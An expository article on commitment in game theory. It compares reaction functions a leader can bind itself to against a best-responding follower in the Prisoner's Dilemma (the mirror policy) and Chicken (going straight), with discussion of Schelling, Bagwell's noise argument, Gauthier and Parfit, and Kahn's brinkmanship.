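# Committing to a reaction function against a best-responding opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

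## The two games and what it means to commit to a reaction function

In game theory, a reaction function is a rule that fixes what one player will do for each thing another player might do. Two examples are "If you cooperate I will cooperate, and if you defect I will defect" and "I will go straight whatever you do". A player who can bind itself to such a rule in advance, and let its opponent know, may be able to change which action the opponent prefers. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes the aim as leaving the opponent with "a simple maximization problem" whose solution is the action the first player wanted.

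*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea from Schelling's 1956 paper on bargaining to Nigel Howard's 1971 book on metagames, the first study of conditional commitments in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on players who submit computer programs. Much of this literature uses games with two players and two actions each as test cases. The best known are the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, which call for quite different commitments.

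### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A prosecutor offers the same deal to two suspects held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the prison story and the name.

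Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner, and confessing counts as defecting. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker" payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate and P, the punishment, if both defect. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002) uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

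| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting either way, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

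Littman and Stone find the same problem in an auction. Two bidders value each of two items at $4. An item that only one of them bids on sells for $1, while an item that both bid on sells for $3 to one of them at random. If each bids on only one item, and they choose different ones, each earns $3. If one bids on both items and the other on only one, the first expects to earn $3.50 and the second $0.50. If both bid on both, each expects to earn $1.

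### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses the contest, and if neither swerves, they crash. Swerving counts as cooperation and going straight as defection, so the same four payoff letters apply. Littman and Stone set T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 1.5 and P = 1.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **A goes straight** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

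If B swerves, A gets 3 by swerving and 3.5 by going straight. If B goes straight, A gets 1.5 by swerving and 1 by crashing. The best move is always the opposite of the other player's. These payoffs differ from the auction's only in S, the payoff for yielding alone, which is 1.5 instead of 0.5. Raising S above the payoff for mutual defection turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken.

With this change, neither action is always best. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection. Chicken has two without randomising, and in both of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and the table doesn't determine which one they reach.

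A driver's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other driver to do. With the payoffs above, going straight is the better bet whenever the chance that the other driver swerves exceeds one half. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the payoffs are −10 for a crash, −1 for swerving alone, 0 when both swerve and 1 for going straight alone, so the chance has to exceed nine tenths. Both versions rank the outcomes the same way, but a crash in Littman and Stone's version leaves a driver only 0.5 worse off than swerving alone, so the threat of one is a weaker deterrent.

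A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In Chicken, the security level is 1.5, because swerving always yields at least 1.5, while going straight can yield only 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 1, which a player can guarantee by defecting.

### What a best response takes for granted

A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the other player does. Write u(a, b) for B's payoff when A plays a and B plays b. B's best response to a is then

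argmax over b of u(a, b).

The maximum is the highest payoff available, and the argmax is the action that produces it. When A cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's maximum is 5 and its argmax is "defect". If two actions tie, the argmax does not determine which one B will take. Littman and Stone suggest that A can play safe by assuming B will take the one that is worse for A.

This formula holds a fixed while b varies, so B compares its actions as though A's behaviour did not depend on them. Littman and Stone define a best-response player as one that maximises its payoff "assuming its behavior has no effect on its opponent". That assumption is correct if the opponent never changes, in which case the best responder does as well as any player could, but it is false if the opponent adapts. Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, criticises the same assumption in the blog post *Confusions re: Higher-Level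 Game Theory*. Two argmax players produce a Nash equilibrium, but each supposes that it can decide without the other noticing and changing course. Appel finds this very hard to accept when the set-up gives the players "mind-reader access to each other".

Best response can mean two things here, and the difference decides whether commitment can work at all in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B may hold A's *action* fixed, as in the formula above. Or B may hold fixed a *rule* r that assigns an action of A's to each action of B's. In that case B chooses

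argmax over b of u(r(b), b),

and A's reply shifts along with B's choice. A player who responds only to actions defects against everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting is better against cooperation and better against defection. A player who responds to rules will cooperate if the rule makes cooperation pay.

The relevant argmax opponent for commitment is the one that responds to rules. It takes A's rule as given, calculates what each of its own actions would earn under that rule, and picks the one that earns the most. It doesn't consider whether A would have chosen a different rule against a less accommodating opponent.

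### The leader binds itself first and acts last

Littman and Stone call a player who adapts in this way a follower. A leader is a player who chooses its behaviour with the follower's adaptation in mind. When a leader commits to a reaction function, events run in this order:

1. The leader picks a reaction function and binds itself to it.
2. The follower learns the function.
3. The follower takes whichever action pays it most under that function.
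4. The function determines the leader's action, and both players collect their payoffs.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, define a reaction function as a mapping from the other players' actions to one's own action. In a game with two players and two actions, each player has only four reaction functions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are always cooperate, always defect, do what the other player does (the mirror policy), and do the opposite. If the leader may also commit to a probability of cooperating, there are infinitely many.

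Always cooperating and always defecting are constant functions. Committing to a constant function is an unconditional commitment, like that of the driver in Chicken who removes the steering wheel. Gudmundsson and Hougaard point out that if the players could choose only constant functions, they would be playing the original game. Policy selection means choosing among all the available functions for their effect on the opponent.

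In the sequence above, the leader commits to a reaction function before the follower acts, and then acts last. In older models of leadership, which follow the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the leader acts first. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan, 2019) explains that this fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the follower's best response to any fixed action is to defect, so the leader may as well defect too. In the paper's alternative, the follower acts first, knowing how the leader will react.

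*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) uses a third game to show how much this order can be worth. Row chooses top or bottom, Column chooses left or right, and Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Column wants the bottom left outcome, where its payoff is 3. An unconditional commitment will not get it there. If Column commits to left, Row plays top and Column gets 2. If Column commits to right, Row plays bottom and Column gets 1. But Column can commit to playing right if Row plays top, and left if Row plays bottom. Row then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so Row plays bottom and Column gets 3.

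Moving second would not be enough to do this for Column. If Row had already played top, an uncommitted Column would get 2 from left and 0 from right, so it would choose left. Row could foresee that and safely play top. Carrying out the threat to play right would hurt Column too, so the threat works only because Column cannot take it back. Harrenstein and colleagues therefore treat commitments as absolutely binding, and as complete, meaning that they cover every possible circumstance. Jason Collins's course notes *Strategic moves and commitment* add that the other player must be able to observe the commitment. Otherwise a player could falsely claim to have made one.

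The same order of events resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes commitment games in which the players first make commitments and then act, and reports that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In those games a player's action can depend on the commitments but not on the other player's action, so a lone promise to cooperate invites defection. A leader who sees the follower's action before responding can make a stronger commitment, because the response can depend on that action.

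### Appel's ladder of strategies

Appel's post arranges strategies on a ladder, according to what a player looks at before choosing and what kind of thing it then chooses. Write A₀ for the set of A's actions and B₀ for the set of B's. An arrow marks a function, so B₀ → A₀ is the type of anything that takes an action of B's and returns an action of A's. The first four rungs, from A's side, are these:

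| Rung | Type | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acting | A₀ | Choose an action | In Chicken, swerve, because its worst case is better |
| 2. Reacting | B₀ → A₀ | See the other's action, then choose an action | In Chicken, do the opposite of what the other driver does |
| 3. Planning ahead | (A₀ → B₀) → A₀ | See how the other reacts to actions, then choose an action | In Chicken, notice that the other driver best-responds, throw out the steering wheel and go straight |
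| 4. Policy selection | ((B₀ → A₀) → B₀) → (B₀ → A₀) | See how the other chooses in the face of a reaction function, then choose a reaction function | In the Prisoner's Dilemma, notice that the other best-responds to rules and commit to the mirror policy |

The swerving example comes from Nisan Stiennon's companion post, *My take on higher-order game theory*, which calls this zeroth-order thinking because it doesn't require predicting the opponent.

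Every rung after the second follows the rule Aₙ₊₂ = Bₙ₊₁ → Aₙ. The numbering starts from zero, so the fourth rung is A₃, which takes a strategy of type B₂ and returns one of type A₁. The long expression in the last row therefore has two parts. The input, (B₀ → A₀) → B₀, describes the follower, the argmax opponent who is shown a reaction function and picks an action. The output, B₀ → A₀, is the reaction function to which the leader commits.

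When a leader on the fourth rung plays a follower on the third, their strategies determine a pair of actions. The leader examines how the follower chooses and picks a reaction function. The follower sees that function and picks an action. Applying the function to that action gives the leader's action. This works whenever one player is exactly one rung above the other. Appel considers it a serious weakness that the ladder has no natural place for two players on the same rung, each waiting to see what the other has chosen.

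A reaction on the second rung and the committed rule produced on the fourth both have type B₀ → A₀, but they arise differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a second-rung best responder defects against a cooperator because defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. The mirror policy gives up those 2 extra points by cooperating with a cooperator. A leader still chooses it because committing to it changes the follower's incentives before the follower moves.

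Appel presents the whole scheme as a rough draft, and allows that it may be a bad framework. The post nevertheless makes two definite proposals for a player who can inspect its opponent before committing:

- **In the Prisoner's Dilemma**, if the opponent runs argmax, commit to cooperating if it cooperates and defecting if it defects. The opponent will see the commitment and cooperate.
- **In Chicken**, if a rock on the accelerator pedal would cow the opponent, put a rock on the accelerator pedal. The opponent will see that the car is going straight and swerve.

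The Chicken proposal appears on the fourth rung in Appel's post, though it closely resembles the steering-wheel example on the third. It selects a constant reaction function, which amounts to an action. The Prisoner's Dilemma proposal can't be reduced to an action in this way, because it needs a rule that responds differently to cooperation and defection. Appel doesn't work out the payoffs for either game or show that no other rule would earn the leader more.

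## The Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates

If we exclude rules that cooperate only part of the time, the mirror policy that Appel recommends has only three alternatives in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so all four are easy to compare.

### The follower's best reply to each rule

| Leader's rule | Follower earns by cooperating | Follower earns by defecting | Follower's choice | Leader earns |
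|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 | Defect | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | Defect | 1 |
| Mirror policy | 3 | 1 | Cooperate | 3 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 5 | Defect | 0 |

If the leader always cooperates or always defects, the follower does better by defecting, as in the ordinary game. If the leader instead does the opposite of what the follower does, the follower has an even stronger incentive to defect, since it gets 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

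Only the mirror policy makes cooperation the better choice. It rules out the two outcomes in which the players act differently, so the follower can no longer get T by defecting or S by cooperating. The follower must then choose between R and P, and R is larger than P in every Prisoner's Dilemma. The leader doesn't need to know anything else about the follower's payoffs.

No unconditional commitment helps the leader here. The best one, always defecting, earns it 1, the same as making no commitment. The mirror policy raises both players' payoffs by 2.

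The follower has to know the rule before it acts. David Hume described what happens otherwise in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. One farmer's corn is ripe today and a neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other harvest. But the first farmer will gain nothing by helping the neighbour once the first farmer's own corn is in. The neighbour foresees this and offers no help today, so both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

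The farmer whose corn ripens first acts last, and so can choose among the same four rules as the leader in the table. According to the encyclopedia, if this farmer settles on a rule privately while the neighbour is deciding whether to help, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. If the neighbour is going to help anyway, always defecting earns the first farmer 5 and the mirror policy earns 3. The result is the same if the farmers draw lots for who acts first after both have settled their plans.

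### The commitment that matters is a promise

The leader needs to commit to only one half of the mirror policy, cooperating if the follower cooperates. It would punish defection even without a commitment, because if the follower defects, the leader gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. But if the follower cooperates, the leader gets 2 points less by cooperating than by defecting, and the follower knows that an uncommitted leader would defect. In the game from Harrenstein and colleagues, by contrast, Column had to commit to a punishment that it would rather not carry out.

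Schelling explains the value of promises through a legal privilege of corporations, the right to be sued. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts. Schelling holds that a bargain requires a promise whenever it "leaves any incentive to cheat". A player can make a promise directly to the other player, who has no wish to release the promiser from it. A threat has to rest on a commitment to some third party, real or fictitious, because the threatened player would gladly release the threatener.

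Promises can be hard to make binding without a court to enforce them. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to free the victim, if the victim could credibly promise not to inform the police. The victim is in the leader's position, since the kidnapper must act first and the victim will then have a reason to talk. Both want the promise to be binding but may find no way to make it so. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who can then reveal it if the victim talks.

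Another remedy is to break the exchange into pieces. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second will be tempted to keep the money. If they take turns making small gifts, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. The game is now a repeated one, so a player can copy the other's last move, a strategy known as tit for tat.

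Schelling also shows that a small change in the payoffs can make a threat necessary as well as a promise. In one of his examples, the payoffs are ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a promise from whichever player acts last is enough. In the next, mutual defection is worse for one player than cooperating alone. With the standard payoffs, this would happen if the leader got −1 from mutual defection instead of 1. The leader's payoffs would then be ranked as in Chicken, while the follower's would be unchanged. Without a commitment, the leader would defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector, to get 0 instead of −1. It therefore has to promise to cooperate with a cooperator and threaten to defect against a defector. The threat alone would fail, because a follower who cooperated would expect the leader to defect, leaving the follower with 0 instead of the 1 it would get from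 mutual defection.

### How accurate the leader must be, and how confident the follower

A leader can base its response only on what it believes the opponent did. Schelling mentions buying a vote in a secret ballot. The buyer can't check how the seller voted, so the payment may have to depend on who wins the election. A single vote hardly affects the result, so the seller is almost as likely to be paid after voting the other way.

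How accurate does the leader need to be? Let a be the probability that it reads the follower's move correctly, whichever move that was. It then mirrors what it read. The follower expects

- from cooperating: aR + (1 − a)S = 3a
- from defecting: aP + (1 − a)T = 5 − 4a

Cooperation pays more when a(R − P) is greater than (1 − a)(T − S), which gives

a > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)) = 5/7, or about 0.71.

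At 90% accuracy, the follower expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. At 60%, it expects 1.8 and 2.6, so it defects. The leader must therefore be well above the 50% accuracy of a coin toss. Errors make cooperating less attractive and defecting more attractive, because a follower whose move the leader misreads gets 0 instead of 3 if it cooperated and 5 instead of 1 if it defected.

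Above the threshold, the leader gains from its errors. When it mistakes a cooperator for a defector it gets 5, so its expected payoff against a cooperating follower is 3a + 5(1 − a). At 90% accuracy this is 3.2, more than the 3 it would get with perfect accuracy. The errors lower the follower's payoff, but it still cooperates because defecting would give it even less.

The same formula appears in a long-running dispute about playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that a player should cooperate with such a copy because the copy is more likely to cooperate if the player does. If the two moves match with probability a, evidential decision theory, which treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other's, recommends cooperating when a is above the same threshold of 5/7. Causal decision theorists object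 that the copy moves independently, so the player's choice can't affect the copy's. This objection doesn't apply to the mirror policy, because the leader sees the follower's move before responding. The follower's choice therefore influences the leader's, and both theories recommend cooperation.

The follower may also doubt that the leader has committed itself at all. Suppose it believes with probability b that the mirror policy is in force, and otherwise expects the leader to defect, as an uncommitted leader would. If the leader reads moves perfectly, the follower expects

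- from cooperating: bR + (1 − b)S = 3b
- from defecting: P = 1, whichever rule is in force

so it cooperates when b exceeds (P − S)/(R − S), or 1/3. A follower who thinks the leader is probably bluffing may therefore still cooperate. Doubt is easier to tolerate than misreading because it never makes defection more attractive. The follower gets 1 by defecting against either kind of leader, and risks only that 1 when it cooperates in the hope of 3.

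When both problems occur together, the follower cooperates if b is greater than 1/(7a − 4). The required confidence rises from 33% with perfect accuracy to about 43% with 90% accuracy and 62.5% with 80% accuracy.

### Bagwell's argument that slight noise destroys commitment

These thresholds treat the follower's confidence as given, but in equilibrium it has to be consistent with the leader's incentives. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concludes that the leader's advantage disappears if there is even a slight chance that the follower observes the leader's commitment incorrectly.

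A game in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), modelled on Bagwell's example, shows why. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays left** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays right** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader earns more by playing right, whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by matching the leader. If they choose at the same time, both play right and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's choice first, the leader plays left, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 4.80.

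Now suppose the follower receives a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. If the leader were certain to play left in equilibrium, and the follower knew this, the follower would treat a "right" signal as an error and play left anyway. The leader could then switch to right without changing the follower's action and get 6.40, so the leader can't be certain to play left in equilibrium. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to play right, as if the follower had seen no signal.

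The mirror policy has the same weakness. Suppose the follower gets a slightly noisy signal of whether the leader has adopted the mirror policy or plans to defect regardless. A follower who is certain that the leader has adopted the mirror policy will dismiss any contrary signal as noise and cooperate. The leader can then get 5 instead of 3 by secretly planning to defect. If the players don't randomise, they end up at mutual defection, even if the signal is right 99% of the time.

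Commitment can lose its value if observing the leader's action even slightly lowers the follower's payoff, just as it can when the observation is noisy. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are then the same as if the action were invisible, because a follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to look.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. If these are allowed, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation, and it gets closer as the noise shrinks. In Huck and Müller's version with 1% noise, the leader plays left 99% of the time. A follower who sees "left" plays left, and one who sees "right" still plays left 49% of the time. Because the leader occasionally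 plays right, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the signal, and this keeps the leader playing left most of the time.

The same repair works for the mirror policy. Let e be the chance that the signal is wrong, and m the probability that the leader adopts the mirror policy instead of planning to defect. A follower who receives the bad signal will randomise only if it is indifferent between its two actions, which means that its confidence in the mirror policy must be exactly 1/3:

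me / (me + (1 − m)(1 − e)) = 1/3, so m = (1 − e)/(1 + e).

The leader must be indifferent too, which requires the follower to cooperate after a bad signal with probability (1 − 3e)/(2 − 3e). A follower who receives the good signal always cooperates. The leader's expected payoff hardly falls:

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leader adopts the mirror policy | Follower cooperates after a bad signal | Leader's expected payoff |
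|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 49% | 2.99 |
| 10% | 82% | 41% | 2.88 |

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so this shows only that commitment can survive noise. Van Damme and Hurkens also propose a theory of equilibrium selection in which players reach the equilibrium that favours the leader. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the result to more players. It shows that at least one of the outcomes that backward reasoning yields under perfect observation survives slight noise, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs.

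Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students in Berlin. In each of three sessions, 20 leaders and 20 followers played the game above for five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. In the noisy sessions, the leader hid their decision in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10% noise.

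| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders playing left, first round | Leaders playing left, last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction has some support among beginners facing obvious noise, but none among experienced players. Followers who saw "left" responded with right in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they always play right. The leaders' choices in the last round were statistically compatible with the randomised equilibrium, but this is a weak test because there were so few players. Huck and Müller offer the simpler explanation that followers mostly believed the signal and leaders learned that they did. If so, commitment survived because followers didn't reason as Bagwell's model assumes.

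Later work supports this. In *Noisy leadership*, Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006) ran experiments with competing firms in which followers saw the leader's action either perfectly or not at all. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see the action, though less than theory predicts. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. Bagwell's argument is little threat to a leader facing a best responder who simply believes the rule it sees, but more of a threat if the opponent reasons about whether the commitment makes sense.

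### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Some leaders might need no contract or hostage because they are disposed to keep their word. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the action with the highest payoff for itself. A constrained maximiser will accept a lower payoff to uphold a fair arrangement that benefits everyone in it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates with those who would cooperate in return and defects against the rest. When it acts second, it therefore follows the mirror policy without a binding device.

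This commitment can influence a follower only if the follower can read the leader's character. Parfit (2001) notes in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that the leader would do even better to seem trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Gauthier answers that people are too "translucent" to keep this up reliably.

Suppose followers trust a constrained maximiser with probability r, mistakenly trust a straightforward maximiser with probability f, and defect against anyone they don't trust. On the standard payoffs, the constrained maximiser gets 3 when trusted and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2r on average. The straightforward maximiser gets 5 when trusted and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4f on average. The constrained maximiser therefore does better if players are translucent enough that r is more than twice f. For example, if followers trust constrained maximisers 80% of the time, constrained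 maximisers do better as long as followers mistakenly trust straightforward ones less than 40% of the time.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, returns to Hume's farmers to ask whether it is rational to *act* on such a disposition. The farmer who acts last is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so reputation and future harvests don't matter. The neighbour will help only in response to a sincere assurance, and the farmer is a poor liar. The farmer does better by receiving help and returning it than by receiving none. But once the neighbour has helped, returning the favour only leaves the farmer worse off. A farmer who expects to withhold help at that point can't sincerely assure the neighbour beforehand.

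The main objection is that a disposition may be rational to acquire but irrational to act on. The farmer should then try to become someone who returns favours, but would be mistaken to return this one. Gauthier replies that we should judge the whole way of deliberating rather than each act separately, and that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the opportunities it creates. A farmer who keeps their word can give sincere assurances, which secure the neighbour's help. Gauthier concludes that keeping the assurance is rational, even though breaking it would benefit the farmer more at the time.

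According to Gauthier, an agent should keep a promise if and only if it still expects to do better by keeping it than if it had never made it. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for a vital interview, may break the promise. But someone who offers $100 for an object that is worth $100 to them must pay in full, even if the owner would have sold it for $50. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader that keeps its promise gets 3, and without the promise it would have got 1, so it should cooperate.

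Parfit is unconvinced. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who becomes disposed to ignore all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. Parfit argues that it would be irrational to refuse and die, even though acquiring the disposition was sensible.

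Gauthier allowed people to abandon a disposition once they learn that acquiring it made their lives go worse. Parfit therefore changes the story so that ignoring threats had already saved the person's life. The disposition has benefited them overall, so on Gauthier's revised view they should still refuse the coconut. Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by requiring that a disposition be beneficial at the moment of acting, but this would undermine the case for keeping promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trustworthiness helps the leader while the follower is deciding, but once the follower has cooperated, the leader would gain 2 by losing it.

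Parfit's objection is a serious problem for Gauthier's theory of rationality but a smaller one for the mirror policy. Parfit agrees that self-interested people should acquire a trustworthy disposition if they can and it would benefit them. An argmax follower needs to know only what the leader will do, not whether doing it is rational. The dispute does matter if the leader will reconsider after the follower has moved. A leader that sides with Parfit at that point and acts accordingly will defect, and a follower who can read its reasoning will defect first. Such a leader would need an outside device to bind it to the mirror policy. But if rational agents can simply resolve to cooperate and follow through, paying for such a device may be "a needlessly roundabout route", as Andreou writes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*.

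## Chicken: commit to going straight

The mirror policy also works in Chicken, but a simpler rule earns the leader more. With the standard payoffs, the four rules compare as follows:

| Leader's rule | Follower earns by swerving | Follower earns by going straight | Follower's choice | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 3 | 3.5 | Go straight | 1.5 |
| Always go straight | 1.5 | 1 | Swerve | 3.5 |
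| Mirror policy | 3 | 1 | Swerve | 3 |
| Do the opposite | 1.5 | 3.5 | Go straight | 1.5 |

The follower's best reply to a leader who always goes straight is to swerve, which gives the leader 3.5. That is the highest payoff in the game, so no other rule can beat it, including rules that respond to the follower's move or swerve at random. By contrast, unconditional commitments fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the follower defects against any fixed action.

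Under the mirror policy, both drivers get 3. If the leader always goes straight instead, the follower gets only 1.5, its security level. The leader gains 0.5 from this harsher rule, and the follower loses 1.5.

The last row describes an ordinary best responder, a driver who watches the other car and then takes the better action. This driver goes straight if the other car swerves and swerves if it goes straight. An opponent who knows this goes straight, and the best responder gets 1.5, no more than a driver who always swerves. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn saw the same danger in international crises. A 1965 review of his book *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books quotes the warning that a side which "desperately desires to make a settlement" without any risk of harm will probably get a very bad bargain.

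Going straight is the best rule only if the follower will swerve. Against a driver who goes straight regardless, going straight earns 1 and swerving earns 1.5, so Appel's proposal in *Confusions re* applies only to opponents who would swerve in response to a rock on the accelerator.

### Why the commitment has to be a threat

If the follower swerves, the leader doesn't need a commitment to go straight, because going straight earns it 3.5 and swerving earns it 3. If the follower goes straight, the leader gets 1 by crashing and 1.5 by swerving, so an uncommitted leader who saw the follower's move would swerve. The leader therefore has to commit to crashing in this case, which makes the commitment a threat. The commitment in the Prisoner's Dilemma was a promise, because there the leader had to bind itself to cooperate with a follower who cooperated.

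In Chicken, the mirror policy needs both a threat and a promise. The leader must threaten to crash into a driver who goes straight and promise to swerve for a driver who swerves, which lowers its payoff by 0.5. The promise is useless without the threat, because a leader bound only by the promise would swerve in either case, and the follower would go straight.

Threats and promises also differ in when the leader has to give up points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader gives up 2 points each time its promise works, and none if the follower defects anyway. In Chicken, the leader gives up points only if its threat fails. When the threat works, the follower swerves and the leader goes straight, as it would have done without the threat.

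An opponent may not believe a threat that the leader would rather not carry out. Kahn noticed this problem in plans for nuclear retaliation. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reprints a passage from *On Thermonuclear War* in which he suggests that a president whose anger had cooled would see that revenge could not undo the damage, and might prefer to make the best of a bad situation. Schelling likewise observes that a threat's credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would hurt the side that made it. He lists ways in which governments had tried to commit themselves, including stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path, staking the nation's honour on its response, and giving the weapons to whichever ally was most resolute.

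Schelling adds that a threat of destruction deters only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. An enemy with no tolerable way out may react "like a trapped lion". In Chicken, the leader doesn't have to make this promise, because the leader doesn't want to crash either, so a driver who swerves can count on avoiding the crash. The threat is therefore enough on its own, though it failed without a promise in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual defection was worse for the leader than cooperating alone.

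Noisy observation weakens commitment less in Chicken than in Bagwell's game, because one driver going straight while the other swerves is already a Nash equilibrium. Even if the follower is sure that the leader will go straight, and so swerves regardless of what it observes, the leader would gain nothing by swerving too.

### The discarded steering wheel

Bertrand Russell popularised Chicken as an analogy for nuclear brinkmanship in 1959, and its best-known tactic comes from Kahn's *On Escalation*. Kahn's skilful driver gets into the car visibly drunk, wearing very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window as soon as the car reaches high speed. An opponent who sees this has to swerve.

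The reasoning behind the trick comes from Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up the freedom to back down. In one example close to Chicken, two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one, and one of them has to reverse.

Throwing out the steering wheel works as a commitment only if the opponent sees it. Kahn remarks that a driver whose opponent isn't watching has a problem. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but plans to announce it a few days after switching it on. An American bomber attacks before the announcement, so the machine doesn't deter the attack.

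The driver must also be unable to get the wheel back. Collins's course notes, *Strategic moves and commitment*, make irreversibility a second requirement. Protesters who handcuff themselves to a railing meet this condition if they don't have the key. Threats from the police won't work because the protesters can't leave.

Finally, a driver must throw out the steering wheel before the opponent commits. If the opponent has already thrown theirs out, doing the same causes a crash, which gives the driver a payoff of 1 instead of the 1.5 from swerving.

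How sure does the leader need to be that the follower has noticed? Suppose the follower swerves with probability p after the leader discards the wheel. The leader expects pT + (1 − p)P, and it could have had at least S by swerving. Committing beats this guaranteed payoff if

p > (S − P)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, p must exceed only 20%. If a crash is worth −10 to each driver instead of 1, p must exceed 85%. If a crash would be serious, the leader should therefore make very sure the other driver is looking.

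Wohlstetter records that Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. Throwing away the steering wheel is cheap and inexorable, but the driver can no longer control the car. If the follower tries to swerve and a tyre bursts, both drivers crash even though the threat has worked. The machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, based on an idea of Kahn's, has the same flaw.

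A leader who seems unable to calculate can sometimes do without a device. Kahn called this the "rationality of irrationality", meaning the advantage someone can rationally gain by behaving irrationally or being expected to. In a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, Kahn wrote that a negotiator who refuses to be reasonable and tells the other side it will have to be has a strong bargaining position, especially with nuclear weapons. But he didn't recommend that the United States try to look insane. He thought a totalitarian state might manage it, but a democracy in an alliance of democracies could not.

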